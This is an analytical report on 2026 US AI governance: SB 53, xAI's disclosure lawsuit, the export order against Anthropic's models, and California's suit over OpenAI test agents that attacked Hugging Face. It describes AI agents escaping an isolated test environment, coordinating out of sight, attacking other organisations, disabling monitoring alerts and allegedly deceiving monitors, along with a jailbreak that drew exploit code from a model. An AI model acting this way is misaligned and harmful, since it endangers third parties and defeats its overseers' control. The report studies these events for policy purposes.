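By the end of November 2026, no legal action seeking SB 53's penalty was publicly known. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July cyberattack, but the caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. He alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which sounds very much like a breach of SB 53, and uses this to argue that the company misled the public.

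The older laws offer remedies that SB 53 lacks. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants injunctions and the surrender of profits, as well as penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant. The unfair competition law also covers "unlawful" practices, which can include breaches of other statutes, so SB 53 may still become relevant to the case.

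### xAI's challenge to compelled disclosure

SB 53 rests on the premise that a state may force an AI company to publish information about its products. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has contested that premise in a lawsuit over another California law, AB 2013, which also took effect on 1 January 2026. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training data covering twelve listed topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The law applies to systems released since the start of 2022, more than two years before the governor signed it.

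xAI sued in the last days of 2025. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its description of AB 2013 as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". A trade secret is information that gives a company an advantage because competitors do not have it. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property without fair compensation, and xAI argues that forced publication takes its secrets in this sense.

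In a 1984 case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can be property of this kind. It also held that a company has a weak claim if it hands over data knowing that the law allows disclosure. xAI can reply that AB 2013 also covers models built before the law existed, while California can argue that a general summary does not reveal trade secrets. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, objects that xAI claims secrecy even for personal data and copyrighted works that it obtained from other people.

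xAI's second main argument is that the law compels it to speak, contrary to the First Amendment. Courts usually let governments require businesses to state plain facts about what they sell, as on a food label. They are much more suspicious of laws that make a company express an opinion on a disputed subject. In 2024 the federal appeals court for the western states, the Ninth Circuit, sided with Musk's social network X against a Californian law that required platforms to report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation.

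On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 while the case continued, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win (PPC Land, 2026). According to Mondaq, he held only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief, so the ruling leaves open whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*).

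Supporters of the law filed briefs with the Ninth Circuit on 22 July. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that companies control what the public knows about how they build these systems, and that disclosure laws can end that control. At the time, CAIDP expected a decision later in the year. Bernal's refusal is the latest known ruling.

Sokhansanj, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, calls AB 2013 modest but expects companies to use xAI's constitutional arguments against other AI transparency laws. He also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have posted their summaries and, unlike xAI, have not sued.

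SB 53 is better protected against the trade-secrets argument because it lets companies redact trade secrets and keeps the most sensitive reports confidential, though this means the public sees less. The free-speech argument could be harder to answer, because a company's estimate of whether its model could cause a catastrophe is partly a judgement on a question that experts dispute, not a plain fact like the model's release date. If the Ninth Circuit read the First Amendment as broadly as xAI wants, the risk assessments that SB 53 makes companies publish would probably be more vulnerable than the incident reports they send to the state in confidence.

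## June 2026: the US government halts a model by export order

California's SB 53 does not expressly let anyone stop a release, and Congress had passed no frontier AI law. But on 12 June 2026 the federal government forced Anthropic's two newest models offline within hours by using export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad or share with foreigners.

Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days earlier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both run on the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public, and its classifiers blocked requests that looked like hacking, including many harmless ones. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive work. A jailbreak, meaning a way around Fable's safeguards, might therefore give a user some of the hacking ability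 that Anthropic had reserved for those organisations.

### From a jailbreak report to a worldwide shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to make Fable identify several software vulnerabilities. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration.

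The two sides describe what happened next differently. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, whose account appears in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks also said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic's Fable 5*, a digest of press reports by The Executive Brief, says that officials checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and then urged Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. In that account, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information and promised nothing. Officials who believed there was no time may have taken that as a refusal.

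At 5:21 pm in Washington on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. American citizens and permanent residents could lawfully have kept using them. But the order applied immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so Anthropic shut off both models for everyone.

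Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. It called the jailbreak narrow and the vulnerabilities minor and already known. It did not mention the exploit code, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 June. By then the company had also tested other models, and it reported that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit.

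Anthropic was defending its own product, but it named the models, so Amazon or the government could have checked the claim easily. The result still does not fully answer the government's concern, because a technique that produces something harmless against an easy target might produce something dangerous against a harder one. Fable had also been on sale for only three days. Anthropic replied that the technique worked only on a "safety margin" of low-risk requests that it blocked out of caution. An outsider would need Amazon's report and the results of the NSA's check to judge who was right, and the order came with neither.

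### What Anthropic did to get its models back

Mythos returned first, although it was the version with fewer safeguards. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could supply it without a licence to "trusted partners" and their foreign employees, and that Anthropic's foreign staff could use it again. The list of partners had roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The government could name every recipient of Mythos, which it could not do for a product open to the public. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable was available again on 1 July.

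Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time but also flags harmless requests more often when people are writing or debugging code. An older model answers the requests that Fable cannot. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did rate the old safeguards that highly, it is less clear why the department needed to shut the model down.

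Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, reports that Anthropic also agreed to look for security problems itself, tell the government about malicious use and contribute to standards for later models. In its own, longer list of commitments, the company offered officials earlier pre-release access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with staff to help them test and a significant amount of computing power. Some of this continued nearly two years of work with the government.

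The order clearly changed what Anthropic did. Anthropic is unlikely to have built the new classifier within three weeks for any other reason, because it considered the blocked behaviour routine defensive work and knew the classifier would annoy customers. It is much less certain that the order made anyone safer. If Anthropic's comparison was right, an attacker who could no longer get this help from Fable could get it from a cheaper model.

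The episode also exposed a weakness in official testing. The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but the finding that led to the order came afterwards, from one of Anthropic's business partners.

### Is using a model an export?

Export law covers technology and software as well as physical goods. If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California, the law can treat this as a "deemed export" to the engineer's home country. The Commerce Department can also require a company to get a licence for a particular kind of transaction without going through the usual public rulemaking process. It does this by privately sending the company an "is informed" letter.

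The department had regularly sent such letters about sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of this one unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world. HealSecurity's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* describes the required licence as "individually validated", meaning that the department must approve it for the particular exporter. A company shipping machines to a known buyer can apply for such a licence, but a chatbot company could hardly apply for one for each foreign user.

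Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found the letter's legal basis "novel and uncertain". Lutnick cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied the ban to foreigners from every country. He also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

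The main difficulty is that a deemed export requires the "release" of technology. Someone who downloads a model's weights receives the technology itself, but a Fable user sees only the model's answers, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules and had said that potential access to technology alone was not a release. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein points out that the House would hardly have thought the bill necessary if existing law clearly covered such use.

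The government had two plausible replies. First, access may give away some of the technology, because a rival can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. Second, Rozenshtein also suggests that certain answers, such as working instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves count as controlled technology. But this second theory would more readily support a ban on dangerous answers than the ban in Lutnick's letter, which covered every foreigner's use of the model.

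Anthropic could apply for a licence or appeal to a senior official within the Commerce Department. A court challenge would have been difficult, because the 2018 act exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies usually use to challenge agency decisions as arbitrary. Anthropic would mainly have had to argue that the order was unconstitutional or exceeded the department's powers, and it negotiated instead. Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later.

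The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, argued that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, as with chips that inspectors can trace by serial number. This objection is strong for models with published weights but weak for Fable, because Anthropic's control over its own servers provided a sufficient chokepoint.

### OpenAI accepts a list of approved customers

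OpenAI was about to release its next model, GPT-5.6, while Anthropic's models were still suspended. On 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government had asked for a limited release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios also reported that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

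Two days later OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to around 20 government-approved companies. Altman had told staff that officials would decide on access "customer by customer". OpenAI's executives could not explain how officials would decide. They told WIRED that the company sent the government a list and got feedback on it (*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*).

On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order telling agencies to build a voluntary framework for vetting models before release. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said it had agreed to a phased release because this framework did not exist yet. Officials were therefore choosing customers without written criteria. OpenAI itself judged that the most powerful version, GPT-5.6 Sol, had not reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

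Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea", but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", as CNA quoted him. OpenAI also said that it did not want government-controlled access to become the norm. The distinction between testing a model and choosing its customers is reasonable. A safety test evaluates the model, and any developer can in principle pass it. When the government picks the customers, it also decides which businesses get a powerful tool weeks before their competitors, and a company it leaves out may never learn why.

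OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after what it called a green light from the government. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and said OpenAI had made many changes during the talks, according to Fortune (2026). The request restricted who could use the model at first, but it may not account for the whole two-week delay, since OpenAI had planned two more weeks of testing by human attackers before the full launch.

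OpenAI had received a request, so it had no formal decision to appeal. It could have refused, but the government had just shut down its main rival's best models. The Decoder commented that the case showed how voluntary the new review really was. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic thus probably gave officials leverage over OpenAI, even though OpenAI had received no letter itself.

### The Pentagon tries to change Anthropic's terms

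Commerce wanted tighter safeguards on Claude, but three months earlier the Pentagon had pressed Anthropic to remove limits on how the armed forces could use the model.

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon demanded that the company permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet do either safely, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

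On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply-chain risk", a label for suppliers whose products could endanger government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could do no business with it, even business unrelated to the military. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes.

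Like any customer, the Pentagon may stop buying a product whose terms it dislikes, and Anthropic did not dispute this. But a designation also restricts what other companies may use in their work for the government. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

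Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, which reached opposite results.

| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit), 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
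| Hostile intent | Required, and Anthropic had none | Not required |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising the government | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Lack of notice beforehand | Unlawful, and it mattered | A harmless error |
| Result | Designation struck down, with a permanent injunction | Exclusion upheld |

The California judge relied heavily on the government's inconsistency. Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security, then days later called Anthropic a danger to national security. After the designation, Pentagon officials kept negotiating and told Anthropic that "we are very close here". The government had also retreated from its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude through a back door once the Pentagon had installed it.

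In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority was more concerned with whether the software would work when needed. Claude had refused some government requests in the past. More recently, Anthropic and the Pentagon had disagreed over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation already under way. The majority thought it reasonable to worry about what the model would do next time. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the statute to require malicious intent as well.

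The majority's concern was legitimate, because a commander needs to know that software will not refuse an order during a battle, but its reading of the statute is very broad. Every AI developer trains its model to behave in some ways and not others, and many suppliers limit how customers may use their products. Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the law now "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The Pentagon would only have to designate a few companies to make the rest careful about the limits they propose.

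Winning in California gave Anthropic only partial relief. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observed that the government "only had to win once". Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* advised that contractors must still keep Claude out of Pentagon work where a contracting officer tells them to in writing. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) considered a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November.

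Anthropic kept its two limits despite this pressure. Purchasing power works on companies that value the contract more than the disputed term, and Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns.

### Emergency power without published rules

The best argument for letting officials act first is that if they wrongly leave a model available, attackers may use it before anyone can prove the danger, and nobody can undo what the attackers have done. By comparison, a wrongful suspension means that the developer loses some weeks of sales and its customers lose a tool. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* therefore considers it conservative to impose a fast, sweeping suspension and argue the technical points afterwards. Secrecy can also be justified, since a public explanation of a jailbreak would teach people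 to use it.

Judges have reasons to leave such decisions to officials. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the Pentagon's designation, it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during an active conflict. The executive has classified intelligence that a court or legislature may lack. It also has some democratic authority, because voters elected the president and Congress passed both 2018 laws that Lutnick and Hegseth relied on.

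But the need for secrecy does not explain why Lutnick, in his letter, withheld the details from Anthropic, whose engineers had to fix the problem. Congress also never decided how capable a model must be, or how easily its safeguards must fail, before the government may withdraw it. A developer cannot prepare for a standard that officials reveal only after the launch, if they reveal it at all. Anthropic argued that if the government withdrew models over narrow jailbreaks, it would halt almost every new frontier model. The government reportedly had no plans to apply such controls to other models with comparable abilities.

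The lack of a published standard also makes favouritism difficult to rule out. Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order and linked it to his own dispute with Anthropic. The California court's finding of retaliation concerned actions in February and March, so it does not show that Commerce had the same motive in June. Publishing the reasons at the time, even without the technical details, would have made the suspicion easier to test. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under George W. Bush, welcomed the settlement but wrote on LinkedIn that the episode showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", Paubox reported.

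Anthropic itself wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases. Amodei had proposed this in an essay earlier that month, on condition that third parties assessed the model and the law protected companies from arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein likewise called on Congress to set standards and a process. Meanwhile, the administration was trying to override state AI laws, which legislatures had at least debated and passed in public.

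A legislature can provide for emergencies without giving up those protections. Italy's data-protection authority moved about as fast against ChatGPT in 2023, but it had to give legal grounds, and its urgent order would have lapsed without the board's approval. It also told OpenAI what conditions to meet. Anthropic's models were offline for less time than ChatGPT had been in Italy, but Anthropic got them back without a comparable public list of what it had to fix.

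## July–December 2026: escaped test agents and the states' lawsuits

The June 2026 export order addressed how outsiders might use a model that Anthropic had already released. A month later, models that OpenAI was still testing attacked another company during a test that no regulator had to approve.

OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two models, one of them unreleased, in a computing environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. It ran them as agents, programs in which a model works through a task by itself. Between 11 and 13 July, hundreds of these agents escaped the environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and data for other developers.

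METR's independent investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) gives the state's estimate of roughly 17,600 hostile actions over two and a half days.

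Hugging Face noticed the attack first and disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company discovered on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack. It told the public the next day. For about a week after the attack ended, OpenAI did not know that its own models were responsible.

Other developers had similar incidents. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Meta disclosed a similar escape at about the same time. Google's models also entered other companies' systems during tests, according to cash.ch's *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken*.

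### Did SB 53 require a report?

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) said the aim was to keep track of the most serious events and deal with them promptly. Constantin, relaying Politico, reports that the attack by hundreds of escaped agents fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules, although it sounds like the kind of event the law was meant to cover.

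OpenAI's newest models very probably exceed the law's computation threshold. The law doesn't limit incidents to released models, so an experimental model should count once its training has passed the threshold. It is harder to say whether the escapes fit any of the law's four kinds of incident.

| Kind of incident | What SB 53 requires | The July attack | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a model's weights | Unauthorised access that leads to death or injury | No reported death or injury | No |
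| Loss of control | Death or bodily injury as a result | OpenAI plainly lost control, but nobody is known to have been hurt | No |
| Catastrophic risk that has materialised | Harm from a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident | No reported harm on that scale | Almost certainly not |
| Deception of the developer | Deception that subverts controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke it, and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | The agents got round OpenAI's controls | Arguable |

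Only the last kind needs no injury or damage, and a lawyer could argue either side of it.

The agents would first have to have used deception, which escaping from a badly built enclosure need not involve. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the state's allegation that OpenAI has tested models which "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". That allegation is about OpenAI's models in general, so a regulator would still need evidence from the July logs that these agents used deception.

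The exception for tests probably would not help OpenAI, because it covers tests designed to provoke a model into deceiving its developer, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking.

The last condition is the hardest to judge. The law lists unsupervised cyberattacks under catastrophic risk, but the episode would also have to show a materially higher chance of an attack on a catastrophic scale. OpenAI's own description of the attack helps the state. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the company called it a "warning shot" and evidence that agents could get round technical controls and "take dangerous actions that no human directed". OpenAI could answer that the agents had fewer safeguards than its public models and attacked a software platform, not a hospital or a power station.

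A cautious company would have filed a report, but a company could reasonably defend not filing one. These reports are confidential, so OpenAI may have filed one. But its later request to extend the law suggests it did not think the existing text applied.

A reporting duty would have done little to speed up the news about Hugging Face. A fifteen-day deadline counted from 20 July would have fallen on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI went public. However, California alleges that an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government health-statistics portal in June, and that in the weeks before the July attack the company ignored or missed signs that agents had left the testing environment. A report about any of these earlier events could have prompted questions before Hugging Face was attacked.

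The 15-day reporting deadline starts only when a company discovers an incident, so a company with poor monitoring has less to report. OpenAI also had to send the state regular confidential summaries of the risks from using its models internally, but outsiders cannot check whether those summaries mentioned the danger of an escape.

Politico's description is less convincing on enforcement. SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks and forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Both duties apply whether or not an event meets the law's definition of an incident. According to Headwaters Wire, the state alleges that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous, robust monitoring that its Preparedness Framework called for. If a court treated that document as part of OpenAI's framework under SB 53, the alleged failure could break the law even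 though the attack did not count as an incident.

### OpenAI asks for a wider law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, a law it had once opposed. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to do so. OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

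The monitoring duty would be an improvement because it would cover the stage when the July attack happened, and developers could no longer postpone a report indefinitely by failing to monitor.

OpenAI defined the incidents narrowly, though, as behaviour that "could" get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The word "could" is generous, because it would catch an attack before anyone suffered from it. The rest of the definition leaves out a good deal:

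- An agent that shuts down a hospital's computers without exposing any records has compromised no confidential information.
- An agent that takes over the developer's own systems has attacked no third party. California alleges that OpenAI's agents did this, and obtained administrator-level access to critical systems.
- An agent that hides its behaviour from the people testing it may never touch anybody else's computers.

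The second part of OpenAI's proposal would address some of these cases by creating a duty to protect internal systems, but that duty would not include telling the state when the protection fails. As Constantin describes it, the proposal also does not include outside inspection or a power to halt training.

OpenAI had its own reasons to ask for the new duty. Anthropic and Meta had just admitted to similar escapes, so the duty would bind OpenAI's rivals too. A company that expects lawmakers to respond to a scandal also benefits from proposing the first definition. These motives don't make the proposal bad, but lawmakers should compare it with the full range of incidents, not only the Hugging Face attack.

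### California's complaint

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and, on the 30th, served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for documents and answers. He sued on 16 November, arguing in the complaint that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and still chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

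Bonta says OpenAI cannot claim surprise, because it had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. It deliberately omitted or removed safeguards from its experimental models while telling the public that it tested these models under strict control and constant oversight. Yet it learned of the attack from the victim. Bonta blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

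He also alleges a pattern of attacks that includes software repositories and informational websites as well as Hugging Face and the Australian portal. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported that Bonta told the press Hugging Face was "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI reported these incidents itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have ended harmlessly inside the company. The true number of escapes could also be higher than 80, because a company can count only the ones it notices, and Bonta's main complaint is that OpenAI noticed too little.

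OpenAI has disputed the suit in the press. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, complained that the state seemed to be targeting OpenAI alone for a problem that all the leading developers had found. He also said that OpenAI had briefed Bonta's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions.

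The point about other developers is partly fair. Cheng (2026) reports in *Rob Bonta* that on the day of the subpoena Bonta said he was looking very closely at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but he has sued only OpenAI. However, a careless practice does not become lawful because competitors share it. Competitors' records are more relevant to whether a careful developer could have contained its agents with the methods available at the time.

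The two sides also disagree about what OpenAI has told the state. According to Johnson (2026), *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI denies stonewalling. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can give officials several briefings and still withhold its internal records. If Bonta is right, the attorney general of OpenAI's home state could not get a full list of incidents even by subpoena four months after the attack.

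The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that Bonta repeated his accusations in his 22 November newsletter. That is the latest known development in the case, and no court has ruled on any of the claims.

### Why Bonta used older laws

Bonta has not brought a claim under SB 53. IBTimes UK describes only two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. He could use a breach of SB 53 to help prove the unfair competition claim, but he can win without proving one.

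The older laws apply to the July attack because legislators wrote them as broad standards. SB 53 instead lists particular incidents, and lawmakers narrowed the list in 2025 until most entries required an injury. The Unfair Competition Law covers all businesses, and it applies to what OpenAI did and said before the attack. Public nuisance law covers conduct that harms or endangers a community or a considerable number of people. Neither older law requires a death, $1 billion of damage or a model of any particular size.

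A similarly broad privacy law allowed Italy's data-protection authority to act in 2023 against a product that did not exist when the law passed. But broad laws can leave companies uncertain about what they must do. OpenAI could not have learned from either of California's older laws how well it had to isolate a test. New York's governor objected to the original RAISE Act on similar grounds.

Criminal law offers limited help because the federal law against hacking is aimed at people who break in intentionally, and OpenAI says that no human directed this attack.

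### What the state still has to prove

For the deception claim, Bonta must identify OpenAI statements that were likely to mislead people. Promises of strict control and constant oversight are good candidates if he can show that the oversight was missing. OpenAI can reply that it did not hide the danger, since few companies have warned the public so often about the dangers of their own products. Bonta can use the same warnings to show that OpenAI knew about the danger.

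To find the testing unfair or a nuisance, a court would have to judge its value. The state argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. But developers test hacking ability to learn what a model can do before criminals find out, and they often have to remove safeguards to measure it properly. If a court made such tests very expensive, developers might run fewer of them. Bonta's argument about containment is stronger, because OpenAI could have run the same test in a better enclosure with people watching it.

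He must also show that enough of the public was affected or endangered. The July attack hit one company, though one that many others rely on, and the health data belonged to a foreign government. The complaint therefore relies heavily on possible future harm, including the claim that any product connected to the internet could be at risk. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which announced the suit, argued that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. A developer that skimps on containment saves time and money but leaves other people with part of the risk.

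Finally, an injunction requires a continuing danger. OpenAI will probably say it has fixed the problem. Bonta points to OpenAI's early October report that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and to research OpenAI published a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise.

Much of this evidence comes from OpenAI itself. If a developer's candid reports become exhibits in a lawsuit, its lawyers will advise it to publish less. Voluntary reporting is therefore a poor substitute for a duty to report, which is part of the case for strengthening SB 53. A company would have less reason to stay quiet if all its competitors had to report the same things.

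### What California could win

A judge could fine each defendant up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how the judge counts violations. If the judge counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the maximum would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000, which is less than SB 53's maximum for a single violation. If the judge instead counted each of the 17,600 hostile actions, the maximum would be $88 million. Counting the people who relied on misleading statements could produce a much larger sum.

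Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. These would be difficult to calculate, because a test earns no money by itself. The state would have to show that the unsafe tests benefited the models OpenAI later sold, perhaps by arguing that the tests helped OpenAI finish them sooner.

Court orders offer more leverage. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could make OpenAI improve its monitoring of agents and adopt other safeguards. Such an order would govern how the company trains and tests, which no American statute on frontier AI does directly. OpenAI also could not treat it as a modest business expense.

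Ho also raised discovery, the stage at which each side can demand the other's documents and question its employees under oath. Discovery could produce the full account that Bonta says he has not received, and a judge would settle disputes over what OpenAI may withhold. Myrow warns that a settlement before trial could keep much of that account from the public.

California has a financial reason to settle. The Los Angeles Times cites a finding that the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about 90 percent of the national total, and that half of it was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. The state's finances now partly depend on these two companies, so if Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI led to an order that seriously slowed the company, it would hurt California's finances too.

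### An agreement from 2025

OpenAI has already made promises to California that could matter as much as the lawsuit. It began as a nonprofit, and state attorneys general supervise how charities use their assets. When OpenAI wanted to reorganise to raise money more like an ordinary company, it had to deal with California's attorney general, Bonta. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes an investigation of a year and a half that included extensive negotiations with the company. OpenAI made concessions on safety and the use of its charitable assets, and agreed to stay in California.

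Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising Politico, describes the agreement as binding and says that it requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. If so, Bonta used charity law to obtain a review of individual models by a body that the company cannot abolish at will, which SB 53 does not require. The committee is internal and did not prevent the July attack, but the agreement gives the state grounds to ask what the committee knew about the tests and whether it objected.

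Bonta had the most leverage before he approved the reorganisation, because OpenAI badly needed his approval. He can now try to enforce the agreement or renegotiate it. The Economic Security Project published a call from EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 Californian civic groups, for him to revisit the agreement. OpenAI's promise to stay in California also helps him, because it makes a threat to leave less credible.

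This kind of leverage is hard to reproduce because it came from OpenAI's history as a charity. It doesn't apply to Google, Meta or xAI.

Bonta's office is building its own expertise through what he calls an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program", according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. After the reorganisation, officials told OpenAI that the state had an "ongoing interest" in the safety of its products.

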